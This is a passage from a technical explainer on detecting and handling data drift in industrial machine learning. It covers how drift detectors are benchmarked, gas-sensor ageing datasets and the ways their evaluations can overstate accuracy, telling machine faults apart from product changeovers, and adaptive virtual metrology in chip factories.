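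A factory can use both kinds of detector. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this at a Chinese sintering plant, which heats iron ore into lumps for a blast furnace. Laboratory results on the product's chemistry arrive late, so the system uses MMD on the process data to decide when to update its model. When the results arrive, a separate check looks for a persistent rise in prediction error. This check can catch concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but only after the laboratory's delay.

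### How researchers score a detector

Benchmarks use data with changes at known times. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a set period after a change begins. The *detection rate* is the share of changes with a correct alarm, and the *delay* is the average time from the start of a change to its first correct alarm.

The *false alarm rate* has two meanings. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, count false alarms per unit of time. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, use the share of alarms that are false, leaving out repeated alarms for the same change. They combine this share with the other two measures:

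score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − delay / longest allowed delay).

If a detector catches 8 of 10 changes, gives 2 false alarms and uses an average of 30% of the allowed time, its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how often the data change. If a plant drifts once a year and CUSUM checks one residual every minute with h = 5, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each real one, so 99.9% of its alarms would be false. On a benchmark with a change every 500 readings, the same detector would raise about one false alarm for each real one, so roughly 50% would be false. The number of false alarms per day is therefore more useful to a plant operator than the share.

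### The classifier can change the ranking

How well an error-based detector works depends on the model whose errors it monitors. Iovine and colleagues show this with three detectors and three classifiers on one synthetic dataset with gradual drift. They use an older score, which is the average time between false alarms divided by the average delay, multiplied by the share of changes detected. A higher score is better. The share of changes missed is in brackets.

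| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 (40%) | 14.2 (60%) | 29.6 (70%) |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 (20%) | 40.4 (40%) | 1.1 (40%) |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 (30%) | 22.9 (30%) | 14.4 (80%) |

DDM is the best detector with naive Bayes, a simple probability model. It is the worst with an ordinary Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and second best with the adaptive version, which replaces branches that have become inaccurate. An adaptive model may correct itself before its errors accumulate, which would leave fewer errors for the detector to pick up.

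The older score also favors detectors that rarely raise an alarm. DDM got the best score with naive Bayes because its false alarms were extremely rare, even though it missed 7 in 10 changes. Under Iovine and colleagues' new score, a detector that missed that many changes could get at most 0.3.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

For their main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues tested 10 detectors on 16 datasets. Some were synthetic, and the rest came from INSECTS, a collection of optical-sensor recordings of flying insects, whose wingbeats change with temperature. To reduce the influence of the classifier, they used a simple one of their own in nine configurations. It divides the range of inputs into cells and predicts the class that has recently been most common in the input's cell.

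Gradual drift was generally the hardest to detect, because the error rate never jumps. ADWIN had the highest detection rate and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. All the detectors ran with their default settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, always tuning them on different datasets from the one used for the test. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point, and repeated the process 50 times. They used four kinds of change: removing examples with high values of one input, swapping the input columns, making one class rarer, and giving one class another class's label.

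The table shows the average F1 score for abrupt changes. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of changes detected. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Labels changed | Class made rarer | Values removed | Columns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
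| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| EWMA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, were the most consistent detectors. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, was almost perfect when the columns swapped places but useless when only the labels changed, as expected from the theory.

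Even the good detectors gave many false alarms. When the labels changed gradually, SEED detected 59% of the changes, but only 23% of its alarms were correct. Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change of every kind, but 92 to 95% of its alarms were false, so an operator would soon learn to ignore them.

EWMA's poor scores here do not contradict the TU Wien result, because the two studies applied it to different kinds of data. Cerqueira and colleagues used right and wrong predictions from a classifier that kept learning, whereas Estaji and colleagues used a continuous signal, which is closer to a controller's residuals. Page–Hinkley was competitive in Iovine and colleagues' benchmark but near the bottom in this one, and the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

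The studies' findings also differ on how much the classifier matters. Cerqueira and colleagues tried five classifiers on one dataset and concluded that the ranking of detectors was largely stable. SEED and STEPD stayed near the top, but Page–Hinkley scored between 0 and 0.06 with four of the classifiers and 0.78 with the fifth, where it tied for second place. A plant should therefore test a detector with the model it will monitor.

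Neither benchmark represents plant conditions well. Cerqueira and colleagues assume that the true outcome is available immediately, and their shuffling removes the natural order of the readings. They also leave out incremental drift, which is how wear and fouling usually progress.

### Detectors without outcomes on the INSECTS data

An older study, by Lukats and colleagues in 2024, tested seven detectors that use only inputs on 11 real datasets. Only one dataset, an INSECTS stream with five abrupt changes, had change times that allowed a direct check. D3 did best on the older score that Iovine and colleagues criticise. It trains a classifier to tell older readings from newer ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. It gave a false alarm about every 20,700 readings but missed three of the five changes. BNDM caught all five but gave a false alarm about every 4,900 readings. Many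 plant operators would prefer BNDM, although its score was only a third of D3's.

Both figures are the best results from many settings tried on the same data, so they are optimistic. INSECTS also suits detectors that monitor inputs, because temperature changes the wingbeats that the sensor records.

For the other ten datasets, Lukats and colleagues had to judge detectors indirectly, by retraining a classifier after each alarm and measuring its accuracy. This favours frequent alarms, whether or not anything has changed. In one dataset, consecutive examples usually belong to the same class, so predicting the previous example's class is right about 90% of the time. A detector that keeps triggering retraining scores well on this dataset because the classifier learns little except the latest class. On most of the other datasets, too many alarms eventually reduced accuracy, probably because each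 new classifier had too little data.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed but usually not what. Engineers have four main responses.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The plant has changed and the sensors are right | The new model learns a sensor's error |
| Recalibrate the sensor | An independent measurement disagrees with it | A model that adapted to the old error is now wrong |
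| Fall back to simpler control | The cause is unknown | The simpler controller may use the same faulty sensor |
| Stop the plant | Continuing could cause serious harm | Shutdown and restart have their own dangers |

The threshold should depend on how disruptive and risky the response is. A chemical plant can't shut down every eight hours for a CUSUM false alarm, and restarting it can be dangerous. The Texas City explosion happened during a startup. A plant could use h = 5 to ask an engineer to check the instruments and h = 8 to switch to simpler control. DDM's warning and drift levels allow a similar two-step response. A hard safety limit should still trigger immediately, whether or not a drift detector has raised an alarm.

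Retraining is the easiest response to automate and may be the most dangerous. In the reactor whose thermometer reads 6°C low, CUSUM would correctly raise an alarm. If an automatic system then retrained on the recent readings, the new model would be T = 54 + 2u, and the optimiser would overheat the reactor as it did with feedback. The residuals would return to zero, so the alarm would stop. CUSUM would next raise an alarm when a technician repaired the thermometer and the display jumped from 100°C to 106°C.

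Checking the sensor against an independent thermometer before retraining would prevent the new model from learning the sensor's error. Testing the model only on recent readings would miss the error, because those readings contain it too. Keeping the old model also helps, since engineers can compare the two models' predictions and return to the old one if the sensor is at fault.

Retraining also needs enough data from after the change. In the DDM example, the factory would have about 155 parts from the period between the warning and the alarm, and the old model would have been wrong about only nine of them. Zhao and colleagues add older examples from similar operating conditions, which gives the model more to learn from. But if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model will learn the old relation from those examples.

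The system also limits the damage from a bad update by adjusting only the last part of the network after mild drift, adjusting more of it after moderate drift, and retraining the whole network only after severe drift. It waits for a minimum time between updates triggered by drift and treats the first few alarms as mild. These rules reduce the risk of fitting the model to noise, but they also slow its response to a real, sudden change.

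Adjusting the process automatically carries a similar risk. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes factories that use CUSUM to estimate how far a process has shifted and then adjust a setting to cancel the shift. In its worked example, the average rises from 50 to about 56.5. CUSUM gives an alarm on the fifth reading after the change and estimates the new average at 55.2, so the first correction would remove most of the shift. If the sensor had drifted instead, the same correction would push a process that was running correctly about 5 units off target.

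After a repair, engineers can restart both of CUSUM's sums at h/2 instead of zero, which makes it temporarily more sensitive in case the repair has failed. It then detects a remaining shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

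## Gas sensors: datasets that follow the same sensors for months or years

Several laboratories have recorded real ageing in gas sensors by measuring the same sensors repeatedly for a year or more, whereas the benchmarks for drift detectors mostly relied on changes that researchers introduced. These data matter for safety because a gas reading can set off an alarm, start a fan or close a valve.

### How the sensors work and why they drift

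A metal-oxide gas sensor contains a thin film, usually of tin dioxide, that a small heater keeps at 200 to 500°C. Oxygen from the air settles on the hot film and traps electrons, which raises the film's electrical resistance. Gases such as ammonia, ethanol and carbon monoxide react with this oxygen and free the electrons, which lowers the resistance. Nitrogen dioxide and ozone raise the resistance.

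The sensors are cheap and sensitive, but each one responds to many gases. An *electronic nose* therefore combines several sensors with different oxides or operating temperatures. Each gas produces its own pattern of responses, which a classifier learns to recognise.

*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) describes several causes of drift. Prolonged heat makes the grains in the sensing film grow, which leaves less surface for the gas to react with. Sulphur compounds, and silicone vapours from sealants and lubricants, bind to the film permanently. In industry, this poisoning is usually the main reason sensors lose sensitivity. Water vapour competes with the gas for space on the film, so readings change with the weather. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* reports on one electronic nose from 2009 to 2017. Its resistance had daily and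 yearly cycles, plus a long-term drift that eventually levelled off. Sensors in the same array also age at different rates, which distorts the array's response pattern, so no single correction factor can restore it.

Suppose an alarm sounds when a sensor's resistance falls 40% below its clean-air value, and a new sensor reaches that point at 100 parts per million (ppm) of a solvent. If poisoning halves the response, the resistance falls by only 20% at 100 ppm, and the alarm does not sound until 200 ppm, assuming the fall is proportional to the concentration. Damp air can have the opposite effect, lowering the resistance and causing false alarms. An electronic nose can also misidentify a gas, so the plant may respond to the wrong hazard.

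### Three years with the same 16 sensors

The most widely used record of this ageing comes from the University of California, San Diego. Vergara, Vembu and colleagues measured six gases with the same 16 sensors over three years for *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes the data in detail. For each of the 13,910 measurements, the equipment passed clean, dry air over the sensors for 50 seconds, one gas at a known concentration for 100 seconds, and clean air again for 200 seconds. The researchers summarised each sensor's response in eight numbers, such as the size of the change in resistance, giving 128 numbers per measurement.

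They divided the measurements by date into ten batches of very different sizes.

| Batch | Months | Measurements | Of which toluene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 445 | 74 |
| 2 | 3–4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 18 |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 101 |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 |

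In the usual test, a classifier learns from early batches and then identifies the gases in later ones. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* reports that accuracy fell from 95% to below 60% after 36 months without drift correction.

Vergara and colleagues proposed an ensemble of classifiers trained at different times. If f_i(x) is the score that the classifier from batch i gives to a particular gas, the ensemble's score is

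Σ β_i f_i(x).

The weights β_i can favour the classifiers that did best on recent measurements. The 2012 paper reports that the ensemble coped well with drift and outperformed competing methods. But setting the weights this way requires recent measurements of known gases, so a plant would have to expose its sensors to those gases.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from a change in the outcome frequencies, p(y), rather than from sensor drift. Toluene makes up 2% of the measurements in batches 1 to 5 but 17% in batches 6 to 10. A classifier trained on the early batches has few examples of toluene and would probably miss some of it even if the sensors had not aged.

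### Testing on the past or on the future

In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) showed how much the F1 score depends on how the data are split between training and testing. They first mixed all ten batches at random, so the training and test data both covered the full three years. They then trained on batches 1 to 5 and tested on batches 6 to 10. The table gives the scores.

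| Model | Batches mixed at random | Early batches, then later ones |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-DC | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble based on Vergara and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.29 |

In the random test, the training data includes many readings from month 36 that are similar to the month-36 readings being tested. The classifier therefore never has to handle readings taken when the sensors were older than they were in its training data, which it would have to do in a plant.

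AutoML-DC, Schaller and colleagues' own method, automatically searches through many models and settings and combines the best, which here were mostly random forests (large groups of decision trees). Its score of 0.76 is probably the strongest recent result for a model that learns only from earlier batches, but it still missed about a quarter of the examples of a typical gas. That is far too many for an alarm that has to identify the gas.

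The ensemble's 0.29 does not fairly represent the 2012 method, because Schaller and colleagues gave its classifiers equal votes and never updated the ensemble after batch 5, whereas Vergara and colleagues used a weighted combination. Schaller and colleagues also infer that much of the drift is linear, because a linear classifier reached 97% accuracy and a non-linear one 98%. But both figures come from randomly mixed data, which their main result shows is a poor guide to drift.

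*Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) used a test of intermediate difficulty. It held out one batch at a time and trained on the other nine, which cut accuracy from nearly 100% to between 85 and 89%. For every batch except the last, the training data included readings from after the test period, which a classifier in operation would not have. The classifier was therefore partly interpolating between known periods.

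Using labels from the later batches can also make a method look better than it is. In *Sensor-Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation*, Lin and Zhan (2026) trained one neural network on old, labelled readings, then trained a second to match the first one's probabilities on both old and new readings. The second step needed no labels for the new readings. The largest relative gain in accuracy was 18%, which would raise a score of 50% to 59%.

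Lin and Zhan were more careful than most, repeating each test on 30 random splits of the later batch and checking whether the differences were statistically significant. But they chose a key setting for each batch by its average accuracy on the validation halves of those same 30 splits. Almost every reading fell in a validation half at least once, so they used the correct labels for nearly all the test data to choose the setting. A plant with no labels for its new readings could not tune the method this way.

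Some papers' main results cover only the gas that is easiest to identify. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, developed a network of simulated spiking neurons that adapts to each new reading without labels. They report that it beat the 2012 ensemble and other methods on the three-year data. However, they compare the methods on whichever gas each identified best, while a safety system also has to work for the gas it identifies worst.

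### When the recording date reveals the gas

Vergara and a partly different team published another large dataset in 2013. They put 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel and released ten gases over 16 months, varying the wind speed, the sensors' distance from the gas source and their heater voltage. They repeated each combination 20 times, which produced 18,000 recordings. The dataset became a standard test of how well software can identify gases.

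Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, found a serious problem with using the dataset this way. The recording times in the file names show that the original researchers measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The original paper's description of the procedure could give the impression that the order was random.

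Suppose researchers record ammonia only in January, when a sensor's resistance in clean air is 10 kilohms, and methane only in June, when it has drifted to 12 kilohms. A classifier can use the clean-air resistance alone to distinguish the two sets of recordings, even if the sensor responds to neither gas. If the researchers split the recordings at random into training and test sets, the classifier will score very well.

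Dennler and colleagues tested for this directly. Each recording begins 20 seconds before the gas is released. They trained a simple linear classifier on the first tenth of a second of 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct gas 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, although there was no gas in the tunnel yet.

The standard remedy is to subtract each sensor's starting value. This reduced accuracy to chance at the start of a recording. Five seconds later, accuracy was clearly above chance, although there was still no gas. The sensors also drifted slightly within each recording, and the form of that drift differed from block to block.

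Dennler and colleagues then looked for the data that drift had affected least. They kept three gases that the original team had measured close together in time, chose a steadier group of sensors and dropped the sensor type that drifted most. Without correction, accuracy was about 75% before the gas was released and barely rose afterwards. With the starting value subtracted, accuracy before the release was slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, then rose to just over 60% afterwards. On the full set of ten gases, the same classifier had reached almost 100%.

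The fall from 100% to 60% is only a rough measure of how much drift had inflated the scores. The steadier sensors sat to one side of the main gas stream and probably received less gas, which would make the task harder. But distinguishing three gases should be easier than distinguishing ten, so much of the original accuracy very likely came from the recording dates.

Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the data without precautions against this problem. Those publications may overstate how well their methods work, and other researchers may have abandoned good methods that looked poor by comparison. Studies that used the data to estimate the distance to a gas source do not have this problem, because they rely on how the concentration fluctuates in the wind and do not try to identify the gas.

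Jordi Fonollosa, who helped create the wind-tunnel dataset, also co-wrote the critique of it. The problem was found only because the original team had published its raw readings and recording times. The three-year dataset contains only the calculated features, so nobody can repeat the clean-air test on it. Fonollosa and colleagues say that they injected its gases in random order, but the gap in toluene measurements shows that the date still gives some information about which gas was measured. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* cites Dennler's work as a criticism of the three-year data, but Dennler and colleagues analyzed the wind-tunnel recordings.

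*A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses the wind-tunnel data to test a method at six distances from the gas source, and treats the weaker signals at four metres as extreme drift. A sensor should give a weaker signal when less gas reaches it. This is input drift, so the test does not show how the method would cope with an ageing sensor.

### A year with 62 sensors

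Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch avoided several of these problems in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (2025). They used a commercial electronic nose with 62 sensors to measure three substances on 40 days spread over 12 months. After discarding one day's measurements and a couple of others as faulty, they had 700 recordings. The dataset includes the raw readings, the times, and the temperature and humidity in the sensor chamber.

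Over the year, the standard deviation of each sensor's clean-air resistance was between 26 and 41% of its average, compared with only about 1% within a single day. How much a sensor varied within a day was almost uncorrelated with how much it varied over the year (the correlation was −0.08), so an engineer would learn almost nothing from a one-day test about which sensors would stay stable for a year.

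The researchers measured every substance on every measurement day, so a classifier cannot identify substances from slow drift over the months. However, they always measured the substances in the same order. For example, the stronger diacetyl sample always came after the weaker one. A classifier could therefore use regular changes in the equipment during the day, or traces of the previous sample, to identify a substance. The raw data are public, so other researchers can check for this by trying to identify each substance from the readings taken in clean air before it.

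The dataset covers only three substances: ethanol and two aromas that matter in brewing, diacetyl and 2-phenylethanol. The results may not carry over to the toxic or flammable gases that a plant needs to detect.

### Two calibrations a year apart

Saarland University's *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors* controls for recording order more thoroughly. Researchers calibrated sensors in April 2023, left them running in an office for about a year and calibrated them again in May 2024. Each calibration used 200 gas mixtures, with the concentration of each gas chosen at random and independently of the others. The time of a recording is therefore not useful for predicting the concentration of any gas.

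In *Interpretable Calibration Transfer and Drift Compensation for MOS Gas Sensors*, Schauer, Morsch and colleagues (2026) used seven of these sensors from two production batches. Their models estimate a gas's concentration instead of identifying the gas. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for acetone, in parts per billion (ppb). The true concentrations ranged from 1 to 300 ppb.

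| Model | First production batch | Second production batch |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, first calibration | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Original model, a year later | 266.9 | 300.1 |
| Original model with a statistical drift correction | 237.4 | 119.8 |
| Original model retrained on about 20 new mixtures | 27.0 | 20.7 |
| New model trained on about 20 new mixtures | 26.7 | 23.3 |

After a year, the original model was less accurate than a constant guess of 150 ppb, which would have a typical error of about 86 ppb. The statistical correction, which used only data from the first calibration, did not beat that guess either.

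Retraining the model on about 20 new mixtures was enough to remove most of the error. For these aged sensors, a new model trained from scratch on the same mixtures did about as well, so most of the improvement came from the new reference measurements. Those measurements take about seven hours, at 20 minutes per mixture, in a laboratory that can prepare gas mixtures precisely. That is practical for a few important sensors but expensive for hundreds.

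Ageing may not explain the whole increase in error. The first calibration included carbon monoxide and ethyl acetate, but the second did not. The original model was trained to estimate acetone with both gases always present, so their absence could have caused errors even with new sensors. Two calibrations also cannot show when during the year the error became unacceptable, which an engineer would need to know to set a recalibration schedule.

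Replacing an old sensor can also cause errors. When Schauer and colleagues applied the model from the first production batch to new sensors from the second, the acetone error rose from 16.6 to 70.5 ppb. Retraining the model on about 20 mixtures reduced the error to 21.2 ppb. A model trained from scratch on the same mixtures had an error of 42.3 ppb, so starting from the old model did help here. A plant that replaces a poisoned sensor with a new one of the same type may therefore need to recalibrate.

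### What happens outside the laboratory

In all these datasets, the sensors received clean air and known gases from controlled equipment. The air in a plant may contain sulphur compounds, silicones, dust and gases missing from the training data. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* notes that no dataset has yet been designed to combine long-term drift with real changes in the surroundings. The Saarland sensors spent a year in ordinary office air, but the published data cover only the laboratory calibrations before and after.

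The datasets also lack a maintenance history. In a plant, technicians recalibrate and replace sensors, often at different times for different parts of an array. A method that performs well on data from sensors left undisturbed for three years may classify the jump in readings after maintenance as a gas leak, or may adapt to a leak as if it were drift.

Some commercial sensors now correct for drift on the chip, which could create a similar risk. If the correction gradually resets the clean-air value to match recent readings, a slow leak lasting weeks could become part of that value. To test for this, researchers would need recordings of slow leaks as well as ageing sensors.

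Finally, none of the sensors controlled anything. The laboratory equipment delivered the same amount of gas whatever the reading was. In a plant, a fan might speed up or slow down to hold a gas reading at 20 ppm. If the sensor lost half its sensitivity, the fan would let the true level rise to 40 ppm while the display still showed 20. A drift detector that monitored only the readings would probably miss the loss, because they would look normal. Regularly exposing the sensor to a known concentration of gas would reveal it.

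## Production lines: telling a machine fault from a changed process

The gas-sensor laboratories left their equipment alone for months, but factories change their production lines on purpose, sometimes several times a day. A motor in a steel mill may start to draw more current because a bearing is failing, because the mill has switched to a wider strip, or because mechanics have fitted new rolls. Operators need to stop the machine if a bearing is failing, but in the other two cases the machine is healthy and only the model needs to change.

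### What each mistake costs

If monitoring software flags a new product as a fault, the factory stops unnecessarily. Treating a fault as a normal change can be worse. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* that software which adapts automatically may adapt to a failing machine. If it does, the alarms stop while the damage continues.

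Suppose a stop costs $5,000 and continuing to run with a failing bearing costs $200,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. But if the line switches products 200 times a year and a bearing fails once a year, only about 0.5% of the changes in the readings are faults. Stopping at every change would cost about $1 million a year, five times as much as letting the bearing fail. To justify a stop, the factory needs evidence that is a little over five times as likely with a failing bearing as with a new product. If a failure could injure someone, weaker evidence would be enough.

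The production schedule can supply much of the evidence for telling a machine fault from a changed process. If the readings jump at the minute of a changeover, the new product is probably the cause, but it doesn't explain a jump in the middle of a run. The repair log can similarly show whether a jump followed maintenance. Neither record is conclusive, because a worn bearing may first affect the readings when a harder product puts more load on it.

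### A simulated rolling mill

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues first presented their method at a workshop in October 2024. They tested it on 10,000 samples from a simulator of a cold rolling mill, which squeezes steel strip between four successive pairs of rolls, called stands. The simulator is based on measurements from a real mill.

| Samples | State of the mill | Abnormal samples | Change detected at |
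|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8,000 | Product 1 | 8.5% | – |
| 8,001–8,500 | Product 2 | 10.8% | 8,010 |
| 8,501–9,000 | Product 2, bearings failing on stand 2 | 77.4% | 8,550 |
| 9,001–9,500 | Product 3 | 6% | 9,042 |
| 9,501–10,000 | Product 4 | 12.6% | 9,515 |

Four standard anomaly detectors, trained on product 1, tended to flag the new products as well as the failure. The researchers' own method has three steps:

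1. It estimates how far the newest readings of current and torque lie from a reference set, and a Page–Hinkley detector watches that estimate for a change.
2. After a change, it retrains a classifier that separates normal samples from abnormal ones, using batches of 50 samples from the new conditions.
3. It calculates how much each sensor contributes to the classifier's output and shows an engineer how those contributions have changed.

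The third step uses *SHAP values*. A sensor's SHAP value is how much its reading raises or lowers a prediction, averaged over all the combinations of other readings it could be added to. If the current on stand 2 raises the predicted chance of an abnormal sample by 20 percentage points on average, its SHAP value is +0.2.

When the bearings began to fail, the typical SHAP values for current and torque on stand 2 dropped well below their levels for the healthy products. The engineer then looks at the raw signals and recent repairs, and decides whether to stop the mill. The researchers tried to automate the warning by running the Page–Hinkley test on the SHAP values. The test detected the change on stand 2 but also raised what were probably false alarms for torque on stands 3 and 4.

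The test was easier than a real mill would be. The failure began partway through product 2, while every other change coincided with a changeover, so someone could have identified it from the production schedule alone. Retraining also needs correct labels for at least the first batch after a change. That batch would contain about 39 abnormal samples during the failure, compared with 3 to 6 for a healthy new product, so anyone who could supply the labels could tell the two apart by counting the abnormal samples. The test included only one failure, which began abruptly. Bearings often wear gradually, and Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty locating gradual changes.

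### A torn sieve and a faster feed

Jourdan faced a harder version of the problem at a pigment factory, where the last step is to shake the powder through a fine metal mesh. A tear in the mesh lets oversized particles into the product and changes the sieve's vibration until someone replaces the mesh. A new mesh or a different pigment can change the vibration permanently. A drift detector can't tell these changes from a tear. Workers inspect the mesh every two hours, but dust often hides it, and laboratory checks take hours or days.

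In trials on a test machine, the vibration changed visibly after researchers cut the mesh. It also differed greatly between runs with intact meshes, so one model could not cover them all. The factory's system therefore trains a new model on the first two hours of data after every changeover, assuming that the mesh is intact. In four trial runs, the best model gave a reading from a torn mesh a higher anomaly score than one from an intact mesh about 91% of the time.

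If the mesh tears during those first two hours, the new model may learn the torn mesh as normal and miss the tear for the rest of the run. Two hours is less than 2% of a five-day run, so the risk is small if tears happen at random, but larger if badly fitted meshes tend to tear early. Inspecting the mesh just after training would remove much of this risk.

A harmless change can also stop a model from detecting real faults. In Jourdan's milling experiments, seven models used vibration to tell worn cutting tools from sharp ones, with an average accuracy of 98.5%. After the feed rate rose by 10%, accuracy fell to 53.7%, little better than chance. A new spindle motor reduced it to 83.4%, and a slightly crooked workpiece to 95.8%. The operator would have had no obvious sign that the models had become less accurate.

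Ordinary drift tests didn't help, because they raised an alarm almost all the time. A short stretch of readings usually comes from one tool in one condition, so it doesn't resemble the full range of the training data. Jourdan instead compared recent readings only with the most similar old ones. This raised the F1 score for detecting the faster feed from 0.67 to 0.92 and mostly didn't flag the crooked workpiece, which had done little harm.

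### Predicting wafer measurements

Chip factories usually measure only a sample of their silicon wafers, because measuring is slow and expensive. *Virtual metrology* estimates the missing measurements from data that the processing machines already record, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested GRAPE, a method that predicts the size of features etched into a wafer, on two Samsung datasets of 899 and 5,798 wafers.

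Both the inputs and the outcomes shifted over the months. Some sensor readings rose gradually, and the measured sizes tended to increase. Choi and colleagues list ageing equipment, process adjustments, maintenance and sensor calibration among the usual causes of such shifts, but they do not say which ones affected these wafers.

GRAPE adds two corrections, called adapters, to a fixed linear model:

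ŷ = ŷ_fixed + ŷ_features + ŷ_offset.

The fixed model learns from the first quarter of the wafers and never changes. After each new measurement y, the error is e = y − ŷ. The first adapter uses this error to update its weights w on a set of sensor features z:

w ← w + ηe z / (‖z‖² + λ),

where η sets the size of the step and λ is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. If the predictions are too low whenever one feature is high, the weight on that feature rises.

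The second adapter keeps moving averages of the remaining error: one for all wafers together, and one for each machine, processing chamber and machine-chamber pair. It updates them as EWMA does, with a weight of α on the newest error. The offset combines the averages, giving more weight to those based on more wafers. With an α of 0.1, an average absorbs about 65% of a new, constant error after ten measurements. For sudden jumps, GRAPE also has a faster correction that adds half of the latest error each time. On its own, this would halve a constant error with every measured wafer.

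The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for an early test on 10% of the wafers, soon after the training period, and for a final test on the last 60%.

| Method | First dataset, early | First dataset, final | Second dataset, early | Second dataset, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | 0.171 | 1.297 | 1.092 | 1.138 |
| GRAPE without the offset | 0.172 | 1.233 | 1.099 | 1.131 |
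| Best earlier adaptive method | 0.165 | 0.231 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| GRAPE | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.796 |

In the final test, GRAPE's error was 84% lower than the fixed model's on the first dataset and 30% lower on the second. Without the offset, the reductions were only 5% and 1%, so nearly all the benefit depended on tracking the average error. GRAPE's advantage over the best earlier adaptive method was only 9% and 2%.

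On the second dataset, GRAPE still explained only 21% of the variation between wafers. It explained 96% on the first, but much of that variation probably came from an abrupt jump in the measured size. Simply repeating the last wafer's measurement would also follow such a jump, but the comparison does not include that method.

The test also assumes that the true measurement arrives immediately after each prediction. If each measurement halves the error, cutting it to an eighth takes three measurements. In a factory that measures one wafer in 25, that would take 75 wafers instead of 3.

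The offset absorbs any lasting error, including one caused by a failing chamber. GRAPE should then predict that the chamber's wafers are the wrong size, so a fixed limit on size would still catch them. But the factory can no longer use the residual to detect that the machine has changed. Engineers could watch the offsets instead. A jump in one chamber's offset would point to that chamber, while a jump in all of them would suggest a new material or a fault in the measuring instrument.

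A fixed requirement is useful for the same reason at the steelworks in Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*. A model there uses the first two minutes of a vacuum pump's cycle, which can last 20 minutes, to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach. The software retrains the model automatically when the distribution of the data changes. Of the three sensitivity settings for this trigger, predictions were best with the one under which the software retrained the model most often, 20 times.

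A worn pump would also change the data and could trigger retraining. The retrained model should then correctly predict a poor vacuum, so an alarm that compares the prediction with the required pressure would still work. An alarm that detects only departures from recent behaviour might stop going off.

### Seventy-two machines in nine factories

A model that works on one machine may fail on another, at another site or in a later year. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) provides evidence on how well a model works on other machines. Its model predicts whether a machine will have a fault in the next 7, 14 or 30 days. The data cover 72 machines in nine factories from January 2024 to December 2025. The researchers trained the model on 43 machines, tuned it on 14 and tested it on the other 15.

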